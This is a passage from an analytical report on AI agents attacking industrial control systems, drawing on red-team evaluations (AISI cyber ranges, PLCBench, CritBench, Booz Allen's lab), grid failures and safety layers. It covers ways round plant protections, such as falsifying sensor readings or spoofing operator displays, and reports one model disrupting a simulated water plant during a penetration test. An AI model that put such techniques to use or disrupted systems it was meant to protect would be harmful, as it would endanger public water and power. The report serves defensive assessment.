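GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per run, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and $429. Both models formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do in its earlier ranges. The cost of a run would not deter many attackers.

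Like a plant's control network, the research network in Zero Energy is separate from the main office network and has its own accounts. But a misconfigured router in the range made the test less informative about crossing between networks. AISI had intended the models to break into outward-facing computers first. Instead, the router let them reach protected internal services from the start, although they still had no login credentials. AISI plans to test future models from both an outside and an inside starting position.

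Other conditions also made the attack easier. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, and no security team was watching the network. One of Windows' protections for stored passwords was turned off because it did not work well in the simulation. Unlike most organisations' networks, this one was small and had no real users or cloud services. But Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said it may be more secure than many real office networks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

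Haigh thinks it possible, perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into the networks of some British organisations on their own. He said the results don't show that a model could evade a capable security team. Paul Shaver of the security company Armadin is more confident about evasion. He told reporters covering the Frenos study that AI agents can already explore networks without necessarily setting off alerts. AISI's ranges and Frenos' planning tests can't settle this because neither included human defenders.

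Safeguards may also offer less protection as other developers catch up. AISI has found that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without a provider monitoring them, are four to six months behind the leading models. Haigh therefore expects open-weight models with cyber skills comparable to GPT-6 Astra's to appear during 2027.

Haigh advises organisations to fix weaknesses within hours and to take offline any internet-facing system they can't scan, update or monitor. A water utility may be able to do this in its offices, but fixes take longer in the plant, and the utility can't stop the pumps every time a weakness appears. A strong barrier between the office and plant networks is therefore more practical for plant equipment than rapid updates.

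### Stopping a service from the office side

An intruder can interrupt a physical service without crossing into the control network if the operator responds by shutting the service down. In May 2021 criminals used ransomware, software that locks files until the victim pays, against the office systems of Colonial Pipeline, a major supplier of fuel to the US East Coast. The company shut down the pipeline because it feared the attack would spread to the control network. The pipeline stayed shut for about five days, and filling stations in several states ran out of fuel. On the scale used here, this was a regional outage.

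*How AI could enable critical infrastructure collapse*, by BlueDot Impact, an organisation that runs courses on AI safety, reports that Colonial paid a ransom of $4.4 million. It describes the ransomware as attacking the pipeline's "computerised equipment". Colonial itself decided to stop the fuel, but this description could give the impression that the criminals had taken control of the pumps.

The attackers needed no process knowledge to cause this interruption, because Colonial's staff knew how to stop the pipeline and did so themselves. They had good reason to stop it, since an operator that finds an intruder in its office network may not know for days whether the intruder has also reached the control network, and fuel under pressure is dangerous if someone else controls the valves. Damage is also less likely when staff choose to stop a pipeline, because they can shut it down in the right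 order.

Some services also depend directly on office computers. In 2017 the NotPetya malware spread through Windows computers and brought the shipping company Maersk to a halt for a week, according to BlueDot Impact. A ship's engine can run without the booking system, but port workers need it to know which container goes on which ship.

The shutdown route matters for AI because the models' best results come from attacks on office networks. A model could set off a shutdown like Colonial's by breaking into a company's office network, without any knowledge of pumps. With limited tool access, it would need a person to run the ransomware. The attacker also can't control how the operator responds. Dragos' account of Monterrey mentions no interruption to the water supply, although the intruder had thoroughly compromised the utility's office network.

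A fuel company may be more willing to shut down than a water utility, because drivers can usually wait a few days to fill their cars, while a town needs water every day for drinking, toilets and firefighting. A water utility that loses its billing system can keep pumping and send the bills later, as long as its staff can tell that the controls are safe or can run the pumps by hand.

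## From access to a controller to a physical effect

Even after an intruder crosses from a utility's office network into its control network and gets a controller to accept a command, the pump connected to that controller may carry on as before. In 2026, several groups of researchers tested how well AI models can turn an accepted command into a change in the physical process. All of the groups gave the models much more than a browser.

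### Why an accepted command may change nothing

A value written to a controller may play no part in the physical process, or the controller's program may overwrite it on the next cycle. Reading the value back shows only that the controller stored it, not that equipment such as a pump will respond.

The intruder can try to prevent the overwriting by switching the process from automatic to manual control, so that the program no longer controls it. But in three of the four simulated processes in *PLCBench*, the test of AI agents on real controllers described earlier, the controller switches back to automatic after about three seconds.

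Protection can also cancel the effect of a command. In the simplest *PLCBench* process, a single tank, the program closes the inlet and opens the drain whenever the tank is 90% full, in either mode. An intruder who holds the inlet open can raise the level but can't make the tank overflow, as long as the controller receives a true reading. The intruder could get past this kind of protection by falsifying the reading, and Langner thinks Stuxnet's makers did something similar with the pressure sensors at Natanz.

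### How *PLCBench* works

Zhou and colleagues connected four commercial controllers, from Siemens, Schneider, Beckhoff and Mitsubishi, to a computer that simulated a physical process. Ten times a second, the computer calculated how the process would respond to the controller's commands and sent back new sensor readings.

The attacking agent had a different goal in each of four processes. In the single tank, it had to raise the level above 85%. In a heating process, it had to push the temperature above 130°C. In a third process, it had to make a heated tank both too full and too hot. In the last process, which had four connected tanks, it had to overfill one while keeping another at a level that looked normal. The agent had to hold each of these states for 30 seconds without a break.

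Five models attempted every pairing of controller and process three times, for a total of 240 runs. Each run was limited to one hour and 100 actions. The model received the controller's address, a short description of the process, the goal and a limited view of the process as it ran. It had to work out which protocol the controller used and which locations in the controller's memory affected the process.

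Before testing any model, the researchers ran a script that already had this information. It reached every goal in 50 seconds to six minutes, including the 30-second hold, so the goals were achievable on all four controllers. An agent that failed usually lacked knowledge that the script had. A model's refusal to take part also counted as a failure.

| Stage | Runs that reached it, out of 240 |
|---|---|
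| Found the service the controller answers on | 191 |
| Read valid data from the controller | 142 |
| Wrote a value that the controller accepted | 141 |
| Wrote a value that the process uses | 137 |
| Pushed the process into a warning condition for 5 seconds | 115 |
| Held the target state for 30 seconds | 75 |

In 98 of the failed runs, the agent never read any data, and in another 62 it wrote a value that the process uses but did not reach the goal. Only five runs failed between these two points, so an agent that could read from a controller could almost always write to it. This was partly because the researchers had deliberately left the laboratory's controllers writable. A plant that lets most connections read but not write would stop more attacks at this stage.

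### The first barrier: getting a controller to answer

Agents read data from the Siemens controller in all 60 runs and from the Schneider in 58. They found the right service on the Beckhoff in every run but read data from it in only 12. On the Mitsubishi, they found the right service in only 12 runs, and read data in all 12 of those.

OpenAI's GPT 5.5 and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash were the only models that got data from either of the difficult controllers. The other three models failed in all 72 of their attempts. Zhou and colleagues can't tell whether the protocols caused the difficulty, because each protocol appeared on only one controller, and the software libraries and connection requirements also differed.

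A comparison test ran the same processes on a software controller that used one common protocol throughout, to see how much the unfamiliar interfaces mattered. All 60 runs wrote a value that the process uses, and 30 (50%) reached the goal. On the real controllers, 55% of the runs that wrote such a value reached the goal. The unfamiliar interfaces had kept some agents from connecting, but made little difference to those that did connect.

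Zhou and colleagues regard an awkward protocol as something that slows an attacker down, not as lasting protection. The results for GPT 5.5, the strongest model in the test, support this, since it read data from the two difficult controllers in 16 of its 24 runs. Operators who count on an unusual make of controller to keep intruders out may therefore not be protected.

### The second barrier: steering the process

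| Model | Runs that reached the goal, out of 48 | Pairings with at least one success, out of 16 | Pairings with three successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 38 | 16 | 9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 15 | 10 | 1 |
| Kimi K2.7 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| Sonnet 5 | 8 | 5 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 5 | 3 | 0 |

GPT 5.5 produced half of the successes. It reached the goal in 38 of the 40 runs in which it wrote a value that the process uses, so most of its failures came earlier, when it couldn't connect. The other four models together reached the goal in 37 of 97 such runs. The overall success rate of 31% is therefore a poor guide to any one model's performance. It would also be a poor guide to the best models available by the end of 2026, because the test did not include the GPT-6 models that broke into the UK institute's hardest office network.

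Some processes were much harder to steer than others. Among runs that wrote a value the process uses, 25 of 34 reached the goal with the single tank, compared with 11 of 33 with the four connected tanks. Pumping more water into one of the connected tanks also changes the levels in others, so adjusting one tank at a time disturbs the rest.

Agents disturbed the heating process and the heated tank in 65 of 70 runs but held the target state in only 39. In the heating process, the target state began at 130°C, but above 135°C the controller shut off the heater and started a fan. An agent that simply turned up the heat would trigger this protection and lose the target state. To hold it, the agent had to keep the process between those temperatures or reheat it after each cut-out.

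All four targets lay within the limits that the protection enforced. The agents that succeeded found a harmful state within those limits, so they did not need to defeat the protection. In the heated tank, for example, the program drained the water when the level rose too high but left the heater as it was, so the tank could remain too full and too hot for 30 seconds. Zhou and colleagues describe these as gaps in the control programs they used for the test, not as flaws in the manufacturers' products. They recommend protecting against dangerous combinations of values as well as single extreme values.

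### How much process feedback helps

An agent that can see how a tank responds can correct its mistakes. To measure this, Zhou and colleagues repeated 90 runs on the Siemens and Schneider controllers, this time also giving the agents intermediate measurements, the state of the control loop and short summaries of recent changes. They still withheld the memory locations and the control program.

Finding and reading the controllers went exactly as before. But of the runs that wrote a value the process uses, 64.0% reached the goal, up from 44.2%.

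GPT 5.5 had already succeeded in all 18 of its runs in this comparison, so it could not improve. The other four models went from 20 successes to 39 in 72 runs. Weaker models seem to depend more on good feedback, although this comparison did not include the single tank and had only three runs per model for each pairing.

This makes detailed process data more sensitive for a utility than it may appear. A live display of tank levels and pump states can't move anything, but someone who has found a way to send commands elsewhere in the plant could use it to judge whether those commands are working. Zhou and colleagues advise against letting everyone who can see such data also write to the controls, though they don't suggest hiding it from operators.

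### What *PLCBench* leaves out

*PLCBench* tested one controller at a time, with no machinery that could break and no operators who might notice a problem. Holding a tank at 86% for half a minute, as in the simulation, would hurt nobody at a real waterworks. A success in the test is therefore a physical effect, but does not by itself correspond to any of the five levels of harm.

The simulated processes were also fast. According to the published equations, the single tank fills from 50% to 85% in about eight seconds with the inlet open, while a town's storage tank may take hours. An agent attacking a real tank would have to wait much longer to learn whether a command had worked, and staff would have longer to intervene. Agents that caused a disturbance typically first did so after 26 actions, and those that reached the goal typically did so after 42. The researchers did not measure whether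 operators could have responded between the first disturbance and the goal.

In other ways the rules made the task harder than a real attack. The agents were not allowed to stop or restart a controller, change its program, or keep rewriting a value in a loop to hold the process in place. The attackers at the smaller Polish heat plant stopped a turbine by putting controllers into stop mode, which these rules would have forbidden. *PLCBench* measures careful manipulation of a process but doesn't show how often an agent could simply interrupt one, which is probably easier.

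The agents had some help, though, because they were told in their instructions that the task was achievable and that they should keep trying after errors. An attacker could write the same instructions, but the task might not be achievable at the target plant, and an agent that believed it was could spend hours on a controller that nobody can use to cause harm.

### What a browser-only agent would lack

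In all 240 *PLCBench* runs, the agent started with a network connection to the controller, a command line, Python and software libraries for industrial protocols. An agent with limited tool access has none of these and normally can't get them.

The exception is a plant whose operator interface is open to the internet. Its buttons usually have labels, so the agent wouldn't have to find the service or work out which memory location runs the pump. That would largely remove the first barrier. Such a site is closer to the runs on the software controller, in which every agent got through to the process and half reached the goal. But those agents received process readings as text, and a text-only browsing tool may get little or nothing from a graphical control screen.

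An agent with a browser could look up the manufacturer's manual, which the agents in *PLCBench* couldn't do because their network had no internet access. A manual explains how a type of controller works, which might have helped with the Beckhoff and Mitsubishi controllers, but it doesn't show what a particular plant has connected to the controller.

### Tests on simulated substations

In a digital substation, the devices that measure current, protect equipment and operate breakers exchange messages over a data network. *CritBench* (Keppler, Gstür and Hagenmeyer, 2026) tested five models on 81 tasks based on such substations. In 30 tasks, the model had to find information in files that describe a substation's equipment and connections. Another 30 used recordings of network traffic. The remaining 21 involved live, emulated devices, and in some of these the model had to open a breaker or change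 the threshold at which a protective relay reacts.

Over three runs, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 solved an average of 86% of the tasks, and the smallest model, GPT-5 nano, solved 43%. The models did well at reading files and less well at acting on live devices, where their scores depended heavily on whether they had specialised tools that handled the substation protocols or little more than a command line.

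| Model | Live tasks solved with basic tools | Live tasks solved with specialised tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 60% | 98% |
| Qwen3.5 | 26% | 82% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 31% | 83% |
| GPT-5 mini | 48% | 77% |
| GPT-5 nano | 40% | 57% |

Models often had to guess at commands when they lacked specialised tools. Qwen3.5 and MiniMax M2.5, which anyone can download, did better with such tools than GPT-5.1 had done without them. An expert has to write the tools, but any number of agents can then use them. Similarly, in *PLCBench*, agents stopped failing to connect once they all had the same simple interface. A limit on what models can do with industrial protocols may therefore last only until someone supplies the right software. A typical task cost about three US cents or less and took around a minute at most.

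Keppler and colleagues write that models struggled with the most harmful live tasks, such as disabling a relay's protection, and often tried to change values that only report a device's status. This is hard to reconcile with GPT-5.1's score of 98%, which makes repeated failure on any group of live tasks very unlikely. The description better fits the weaker models or the runs without specialised tools.

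The live tasks also ended at an earlier stage than those in *PLCBench*. A model succeeded when an emulated device recorded that its breaker was open or its setting had changed. No current flowed and nothing else on the grid responded, so *CritBench* tests whether a model can issue a valid command to substation equipment, but not whether the command would cut anyone's power. The emulated devices ran standard protocol software, and relays from different manufacturers may behave differently.

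A model limited to text could do the file-reading tasks if a person pasted in the files. But operators don't normally publish these files, so that person would probably need to already be an employee or an intruder.

### Booz Allen's laboratory factory

The consulting company Booz Allen Hamilton tested models on a larger set-up, an isolated laboratory in Virginia that imitates a factory. The laboratory has hundreds of devices, including real controllers, a SCADA system, a motor and a robotic arm, on a network divided into office and production zones. The company published preliminary findings on 6 October 2026. According to InfoCom's *Η Booz Allen προειδοποιεί για ταχύτατες επιθέσεις AI σε βιομηχανικά συστήματα* (2026), it used two advanced models and did not disclose which.

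The models achieved all eight goals Booz Allen had set. In one run, a model went from the edge of the network to acting inside the control zone in just over 16 minutes. In another, a model found the robotic arm, gained administrator rights and moved it. Help Net Security reports that the models relied mainly on default passwords and the devices' own protocols. A skilled engineer could have done the same, but the work would normally have taken several specialists days.

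In one test, a model tried to alter the operators' display, but the control room screens did not change because it had edited the wrong version. It then worked out which version the control room was using and took over the full screen. An attacker who can change both the process and the display can hide the physical effect from the operators who would otherwise reverse it, as Stuxnet did.

The eight out of eight result counts goals reached, and the press accounts don't give the number of attempts each goal took. It therefore can't be compared directly with 75 successes in 240 runs, a figure that includes failed attempts. It is also unclear whether the 16 minutes included time spent waiting for people.

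Booz Allen required human approval before the models exploited any weakness or caused any physical action. This requirement protected the laboratory's equipment, and an attacker could drop it. But a reviewer can stop a mistaken action before it exposes the intruder or breaks something, so the models might have done worse without it. Accounts differ slightly on what other help the models received. Help Net Security writes that they were given only the boundaries of the networks, while InfoCom writes that they were also given general directions. Both report that the models received no technical documents or program code.

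Several defences worked, at least for a while. Firewalls, separated networks and security software slowed the models down or flagged their activity. One controller at first rejected a command to stop. In one run, a motor would not start remotely because someone had set it to local control, which means a person has to start it at the machine. The models often found another way, but in the accounts published so far, no security team was working against them. At a plant with people watching, a delay or a warning could have been enough for staff to stop the attack.

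The clearest physical effect in any of these tests was the movement of a real robotic arm, which was controlled and broke nothing. An arm may be an easier target than a water system. Before moving it, the model read the arm's movement limits and protected zones. A pump's controller usually has no comparable description of the pipes it feeds, so a model can't learn from it how a change in pressure will affect a street downstream.

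Booz Allen has a commercial interest in these dangers. It sells Vellox Labs Guile, which uses false leads to lure AI attackers away from real systems, and launched it alongside an earlier report on AI attackers, according to ExecutiveBiz's *Booz Allen*. The company claimed that its countermeasures cut such attackers' success by more than 95%, but The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* notes that nobody has independently verified that figure. ExecutiveBiz's *Booz Allen Hamilton, OpenAI Team Up to Accelerate Secure AI* describes the company's partnership with OpenAI to bring AI into defence and critical infrastructure. The laboratory results may still be right, but outsiders would need the number of attempts and the names of the models to check them.

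### Disruption by accident

An agent can also cause a physical effect without meaning to. Many older controllers were built to communicate with a few known machines at a steady pace, and their small processors may have to answer messages while running the control program. A burst of unexpected traffic, or a message in an unfamiliar form, can make such a controller stop responding. NIST's guide to industrial security records cases in which routine scans, meant only to find out what was on the network, disrupted equipment.

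Because of this risk, Zhou and colleagues limited their *PLCBench* agents to ten successful operations a second on each controller and told them not to repeat broad scans after finding the right service. An intruder's agent would have no such limits unless somebody added them. The *PLCBench* agents also often learned what a value did by changing it and watching the process. In a working plant, each of these experiments could stop a pump or open a valve.

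In *Measuring Safety in Autonomous Penetration Testing*, a small student project at Stanford University, Ho asked four models to find security weaknesses in a business website and a simulated water-treatment plant. The models were supposed to act as penetration testers, who break into systems with the owner's permission and try not to disrupt them. Each model had 30 minutes per target and rules on how to behave. Every 20 seconds, a program checked whether the service still worked and, at the water plant, whether the chemical levels were safe.

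Three of the models left the water plant working throughout. In the run with Anthropic's Claude Haiku, the plant passed only 17% of the checks, so it was out of order or unsafe for about 25 of the 30 minutes. Haiku had found eight of the plant's ten known weaknesses, while the others found one or two. They may have left the plant working only because they made too little progress to disturb it.

One run per model on each target is too few to establish how often this happens or which model is safest. Ho presents the project as a trial of the method and warns against reading it as a ranking. The risk management measure also needs work, because a run with no risky actions should score 1 under the published formula, but the runs with no recorded violations scored 0.69. The failed availability checks are easier to interpret, and they show that a model can disrupt a simulated plant even when its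 task is to help protect it.

A browser is less likely than a scanning program to overload a controller, because it sends fewer requests and most of them go to a web server. On an exposed control screen, the greater danger is that the agent presses a button to find out what it does. If the button stops a town's only well, the agent interrupts the local water supply, even if it was only collecting information. The accident would also alert the staff, who might then take the screen offline before anyone could use it for a more damaging attack.

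## What limits the damage in a plant and on a power grid

An intruder who forces a pump to keep running changes the process but may not damage anything. Engineers expect pumps to jam, sensors to fail and staff to make mistakes, so they put several kinds of protection between a fault and serious harm. Most of these protections work just as well against an intruder or AI agent that can't switch them off.

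### Layers of protection in a plant

The table shows six layers of protection at a waterworks whose storage tank is filling too fast, and how an intruder in the control network might get around each one.

| Layer | What it does at the tank | How an intruder might get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Control limits | The controller's program closes the inlet at a set level | Change the program or falsify the level reading |
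| Alarms | Staff get a warning that the level is high | Falsify the reading or suppress the warning |
| Independent safety system | A separate level switch cuts power to the pump | Only with a path to the switch, which may have its own wiring |
| Mechanical protection | An overflow pipe carries surplus water away; relief valves release pressure | No way to do so from a distance |
| Storage | Free space in the tank gives staff time | Start when the tank is nearly full |
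| Manual operation | Staff go to the site and stop the pump by hand | Hide the problem so that they come late |

Control limits and alarms often rely on the same sensor, so one false reading can defeat both. Safety engineers therefore care as much about whether the layers of protection are independent as about how many there are. Suppose an alarm fails to bring a response one time in ten, and a separate switch fails one time in a hundred. If the failures are independent, both happen together one time in a thousand. But an intruder who can reach both can disable both on purpose, so the calculation no longer holds. The intruders who installed the Triton malware had reached a plant's safety controllers, so a safety system on a network may be within an intruder's reach.

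An attacker who only wants to interrupt service may settle for triggering the protection, because a switch that cuts power to the pump also leaves the town without new water until someone resets the switch.

### A tank that overflows

Suppose a tank holds 1,000 cubic metres and is 70% full when an intruder forces the inlet pump to stay on. The tank gains 100 cubic metres an hour and has room for 300, so it overflows after three hours. If staff notice and stop the pump after four hours, 100 cubic metres will have spilled. An independent level switch that stops the pump before the tank is full would prevent the spill.

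The loss equals the extra water that flows in before the pump stops, minus the free space at the start. Changing one assumption at a time shows how much each affects the loss.

| Change to the example | Tank is full after | Water lost |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 3 hours | 100 m³ |
| Staff notice after 2 hours | Not reached | 0 |
| Staff notice after 8 hours | 3 hours | 500 m³ |
| Tank starts 85% full | 1.5 hours | 250 m³ |
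| Tank gains 150 m³ an hour | 2 hours | 300 m³ |
| Independent switch stops the pump | Not reached | 0 |

If the switch works, it makes no difference when staff notice, how full the tank was or how fast it filled. Without a working switch, the delay before somebody stops the pump matters most. An intruder who starts at eleven at night, at a site where nobody works until seven, needs no skill to get the eight-hour result. Falsifying the level reading has the same effect during the day, because staff then learn of the overflow only when someone sees the water.

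Spilling 500 cubic metres of drinking water into a ditch is a nuisance, but the same mistake at a fuel depot can cause an explosion. In December 2005 a petrol tank at Buncefield, north of London, overflowed after its gauge stuck and the separate high-level switch that should have stopped the filling didn't work. The vapour exploded and injured more than 40 people. No intruder was involved, but the accident shows that an independent switch can only prevent an overflow if someone keeps it working.

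If the pump is stopped, the tank empties instead of overflowing. If the town uses 100 cubic metres an hour, a tank that is 70% full lasts seven hours. A high-level switch doesn't help, because it can only stop a pump. The town depends on staff restarting the pump before the stored water runs out, as they did in Braham.

### The Aurora generator test

Commands can waste water, and they can also destroy heavy machinery. In March 2007 engineers at the Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research centre, used only digital commands to wreck a 27-ton diesel generator in an experiment known as the Aurora test. *How 30 Lines of Code Blew Up a 27-Ton Generator* (Greenberg, 2020) describes the experiment. Michael Assante, who later wrote the two-stage model of industrial attacks with Robert Lee, was one of the people behind it.

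The engineers repeatedly opened and closed the breaker that connected the generator to the grid. A connected generator turns in step with the grid. When the breaker opens, the generator drifts out of step, and when the breaker closes again, the much stronger grid suddenly forces the rotor back into step. After several of these jolts, the generator was shaking, shedding parts and pouring out smoke.

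The engineers ran the test as if an attacker already controlled the protective relay that operated the breaker. Such a relay normally prevents this kind of connection, but they had reprogrammed it to make one. They didn't have to break into a power company, find the relay or get past a second device that checked whether the generator was in step. An agent with limited tools has none of the access that the engineers started with.

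The Aurora test therefore shows that commands can break a generator, but it gives little evidence of how often an attacker could get that far. It also used only one generator, with an output of 2.25 megawatts (MW). Losing a generator that size would barely affect a large grid, but its owner would have to replace it.

### Reserves on a power grid

A power grid must at every moment produce as much electricity as its customers use. If a power station fails, the remaining generators slow down slightly and the grid's frequency falls below its normal value, which is 50 hertz (cycles per second) in Europe. The momentum of the spinning machines, called inertia, slows this fall and gives reserve power time to respond.

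The *Load Frequency Control Annual Report 2025* (2026), from ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's grid operators, describes how the reserves act in stages. Containment reserves respond automatically, typically within 30 seconds, and stop the frequency from falling further. Restoration reserves then replace them and bring the frequency back to 50 hertz. A control computer activates some of these every few seconds, and staff activate others by hand. Continental Europe allows 15 minutes for the whole recovery. In 2025 its frequency was more than 0.05 hertz from the target for 13,922 minutes, which is under 3% of the year and within the limit of 15,000.

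Grid operators in continental Europe have long sized their containment reserves for a sudden loss of 3,000 MW of generation, the worst combination of failures they expected. They share these reserves across a grid that reaches from Portugal to Turkey and Ukraine. The reserves also cover a sudden drop in demand.

Since December 2025, grid operators have used 3,000 MW as a starting value for the reserve. They simulate at least 200 years of failures and ordinary fluctuations, minute by minute. If the reserve proves too small more than once in 20 years on average, they add 100 MW and run the simulation again. *Assumptions and methodology for a probabilistic FCR dimensioning* (2025), published by the Italian energy regulator ARERA, describes this new method, and the amended version of ENTSO-E's *Policy on Load-Frequency Control and Reserves* (2019) makes it part of the agreement between the operators.

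These reserves are large compared with most of the targets that attackers have reached. If each of the 700 French sites hit in October 2026 had suddenly drawn an extra 50 kilowatts (kW) to heat its refrigerators, the added demand would have been 35 MW, just over 1% of the reserve. But the simulations use random failures, and an attacker could disconnect many power stations in the same minute.

If the reserves aren't enough, the grid automatically disconnects some customers to keep the power on for the rest, which engineers call load shedding. Operators also plan so that the grid can lose any single line or generator without overloading the others. A cascade begins when these precautions fail and each disconnection causes the next. For example, when an overloaded line disconnects, its power moves to neighbouring lines, which may then overload too.

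### The Iberian blackout

On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all their power in a cascade that began with a loss smaller than the reserve. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) calls it Europe's most severe blackout in more than 20 years. More than 75 people worked on Spain's investigation of the computer systems, which found security weaknesses but "no evidence of cyber-incident or cyber-attack" as the cause (Government of Spain, 2025). The chair of ENTSO-E's board, Damian Cortinas, also said that nothing in the organization's findings pointed to an attack (Insurance Journal, 2025).

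The main events took about half a minute. Most of the times below come from ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), and the time of the collapse comes from the Spanish government.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | Generators producing 355 MW disconnect in Granada |
| 12:33:16 | Another 727 MW disconnect in Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | Another 928 MW disconnect across five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Frequency falls and the peninsula loses step with the rest of Europe |
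| 12:33:21 | The ordinary power lines to France and Morocco disconnect |
| 12:33:30 | The Spanish system collapses |

The three disconnections totaled 2,010 MW, well below the 3,000 MW reserve. According to Digital Substation, grid operators had calculated that morning that the system could withstand the loss of any single element. These calculations and the reserve did not prevent the blackout, because the problem began with voltage.

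Frequency is nearly the same everywhere on a connected grid, but voltage differs from place to place. Grid operators control voltage largely with reactive power, which moves back and forth between equipment and the grid without doing useful work. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage around it. If that equipment disconnects, the voltage rises.

Power flows in the Spanish grid had been swinging since shortly after noon. The operator calmed these swings with measures that also reduced the flow on some lines, and a lightly loaded line raises the voltage. Many renewable generators absorbed reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, so when they produced less, they also absorbed less. Some conventional power stations did less to control the voltage than the rules required. Staff had to manually connect the grid's reactors, which are coils that absorb reactive power.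 At 12:32 about 58% of the reactors' capacity was connected, and there was no time to connect the rest.

Generators disconnect themselves to avoid damage when the voltage gets too high. Spain allowed up to 435 kilovolts on lines where Portugal allowed 420, which left little room before generators disconnected. Each generator that disconnected stopped absorbing reactive power, and the voltage rose further. ENTSO-E's panel found that many generators had protection settings that broke the rules or did not suit the grid's needs. According to Digital Substation's summary of the panel's report, at least ten disconnections broke the rules.

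Spain lost 15 gigawatts, about 60% of its supply, in five seconds, according to La Nación's *España afirma que apagón se debió a factores técnicos, no a ciberataque*. The frequency fell to 48 hertz, as Carbon Brief's *What we do and do not know about the blackout* reports, and automatic load shedding began. Load shedding is the right response to a shortage of power, but it doesn't lower an excessive voltage, and it disconnected equipment that had been absorbing some reactive power. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* quotes the panel's finding that even much higher inertia would not have kept the peninsula synchronized with Europe.

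ENTSO-E (2026) attributes the blackout to many interacting factors and doesn't assign legal responsibility. The Spanish government's report of June 2025 put more emphasis on particular decisions. For example, on the evening before the blackout, the grid operator learned that a power station meant to help control the voltage would be unavailable, and did not replace it for the middle of the next day.

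An attack that disconnected the same 2,010 MW would probably not cause a blackout on most days. The disconnection triggered one that day because the voltage was already unstable and had little room to rise. An attacker would have to know when the grid is in such a state, or be lucky. A language model could read the panel's report and explain these conditions, but an agent with limited tool access can't see live voltages across Spain.

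The blackout weakens the argument that an attack is harmless if the loss it causes is smaller than the reserve. Where and how fast a loss happens can matter more than its size, and protective equipment can spread a failure if its settings are wrong. Some protection still worked and disconnected the lines to France, which kept the failure from significantly disturbing the rest of Europe.

Portugal was able to restore its grid in 12 hours and Spain in 16, largely because the generators had disconnected before they broke. If many large machines had been destroyed, as the generator in the Aurora test was, restoration would have had to wait for repairs, and manufacturers can take a year or more to supply a large transformer. The failed 2016 attack on protective relays in Ukraine matters because without relays, an outage could last months instead of hours.

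### Could hijacked appliances destabilise a grid?

*BlackIoT* (Soltan, Mittal and Poor, 2018) argues that an attacker might try to disrupt a power grid by taking over the appliances that use its electricity, without entering any power company's network. Air conditioners and water heaters use a kilowatt or more each, and many are connected to the internet. If an attacker switched on enough of them at once, demand would jump before the grid operator could react. The grid's frequency would fall, or some lines would be overloaded.

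In a simulation of the Polish grid at its peak in the summer of 2008, an increase in demand of only 1% started a cascade that disconnected 263 lines and left 86% of the demand without power. The researchers estimated that an attacker would need to control about 210,000 air conditioners, which at a kilowatt each would add 210 MW, a small fraction of Europe's reserve. In this simulation, the danger came from overloaded lines, which a reserve elsewhere on the continent can't relieve.

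Huang, Cardenas and Baldick (2019) replied in *Not Everything is Dark and Gloomy* that a fair test has to include a real grid's protections, such as load shedding and relays. They simulated attacks on a North American regional grid with more than 5,000 connection points. Some attacks split the grid into parts or forced it to disconnect customers, but the protections prevented a complete blackout in a wide range of attacks, including stronger ones than those in the 2018 study.

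The reply is convincing against the claim that a 1% jump in demand would normally black out a country, because demand often changes by more than that over an hour and grid operators prepare for sudden failures. But load shedding contains an attack by cutting off some customers, and if these include several towns, there is still a regional outage.

Both studies also rely on simulations of the grid. Huang and colleagues assumed that protections work as designed. In Spain, many protection settings did not match the rules, and load shedding was the wrong remedy for high voltage. Huang and colleagues' results concern sudden changes in demand, so the Spanish case doesn't refute them, but they are harder to apply to a grid whose settings nobody has checked.

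Cardenas later qualified this reassurance in *MaDIoT 2.0* (2022), a paper written with Shekari and Beyah. It found that an attacker who knows the grid's condition can do more harm by choosing when and where to switch the appliances on. This kind of attack needs fewer appliances but much better information. A model with a browser could help gather public information about a grid, but it would still need to control a very large number of appliances. No one has demonstrated such an attack on a real grid.

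### Solar inverters and vendor clouds

Solar inverters offer a more centralised way to change a grid's balance. An inverter turns a solar panel's output into the kind of current the grid uses. Most new ones connect to the manufacturer's servers so owners can follow their panels' output on a phone and the manufacturer can install updates. Whoever controls those servers may be able to change the settings of every connected inverter.

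Forescout's *SUN:DOWN* (2025) reported 46 new security flaws in products from three large manufacturers, Sungrow, Growatt and SMA. Some would have let an attacker take over users' accounts or devices. Forescout cited an estimate that an attacker would need to control 4,500 MW to push Europe's grid frequency down to 49 hertz, at which load shedding begins. That is less than 2% of Europe's installed solar capacity. The attacker would need a larger share in practice, because panels rarely produce their full output and produce nothing at night.

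*Solutions for PV Cyber Risks to Grid Stability* (2025), written by the consulting company DNV for the trade association SolarPower Europe, found that an attack on 3,000 MW could have serious effects. More than a dozen manufacturers each had well over that amount connected to their systems. Neither report shows that one attacker could take over such a fleet and switch it off without being stopped. Forescout sells security products, and the manufacturers fixed the flaws it reported.

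But remote control on this scale does exist. Reuters reported in 2025 that inverters in the United States and elsewhere had been disabled from China the previous November, which led to a dispute between two suppliers. The number of inverters disabled is unclear, and the grid kept working.

An agent with limited tools could in principle use these services, as it could other vendor cloud accounts, but the harm depends on whose account it gets into. If a typical home system produces 5 kW, the agent would need 600,000 homeowners' accounts to control 3,000 MW. An installer's account might cover hundreds of homes, and an administrator's account at the manufacturer could cover all of them. An attack on 3,000 MW would depend on a serious weakness at one company, such as a stolen administrator's password.

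In Spain, small solar systems also added to the cascade, though no one had attacked them. Many disconnected as the voltage rose, and the local grid companies couldn't see the systems' output in real time. If an attack started a similar failure, the companies would have trouble seeing it in time.

### Running a plant by hand

Manual operation got the water running again in Braham and the power back on in Ukraine in 2015, but a plant may have to rely on it for much longer than a few hours.

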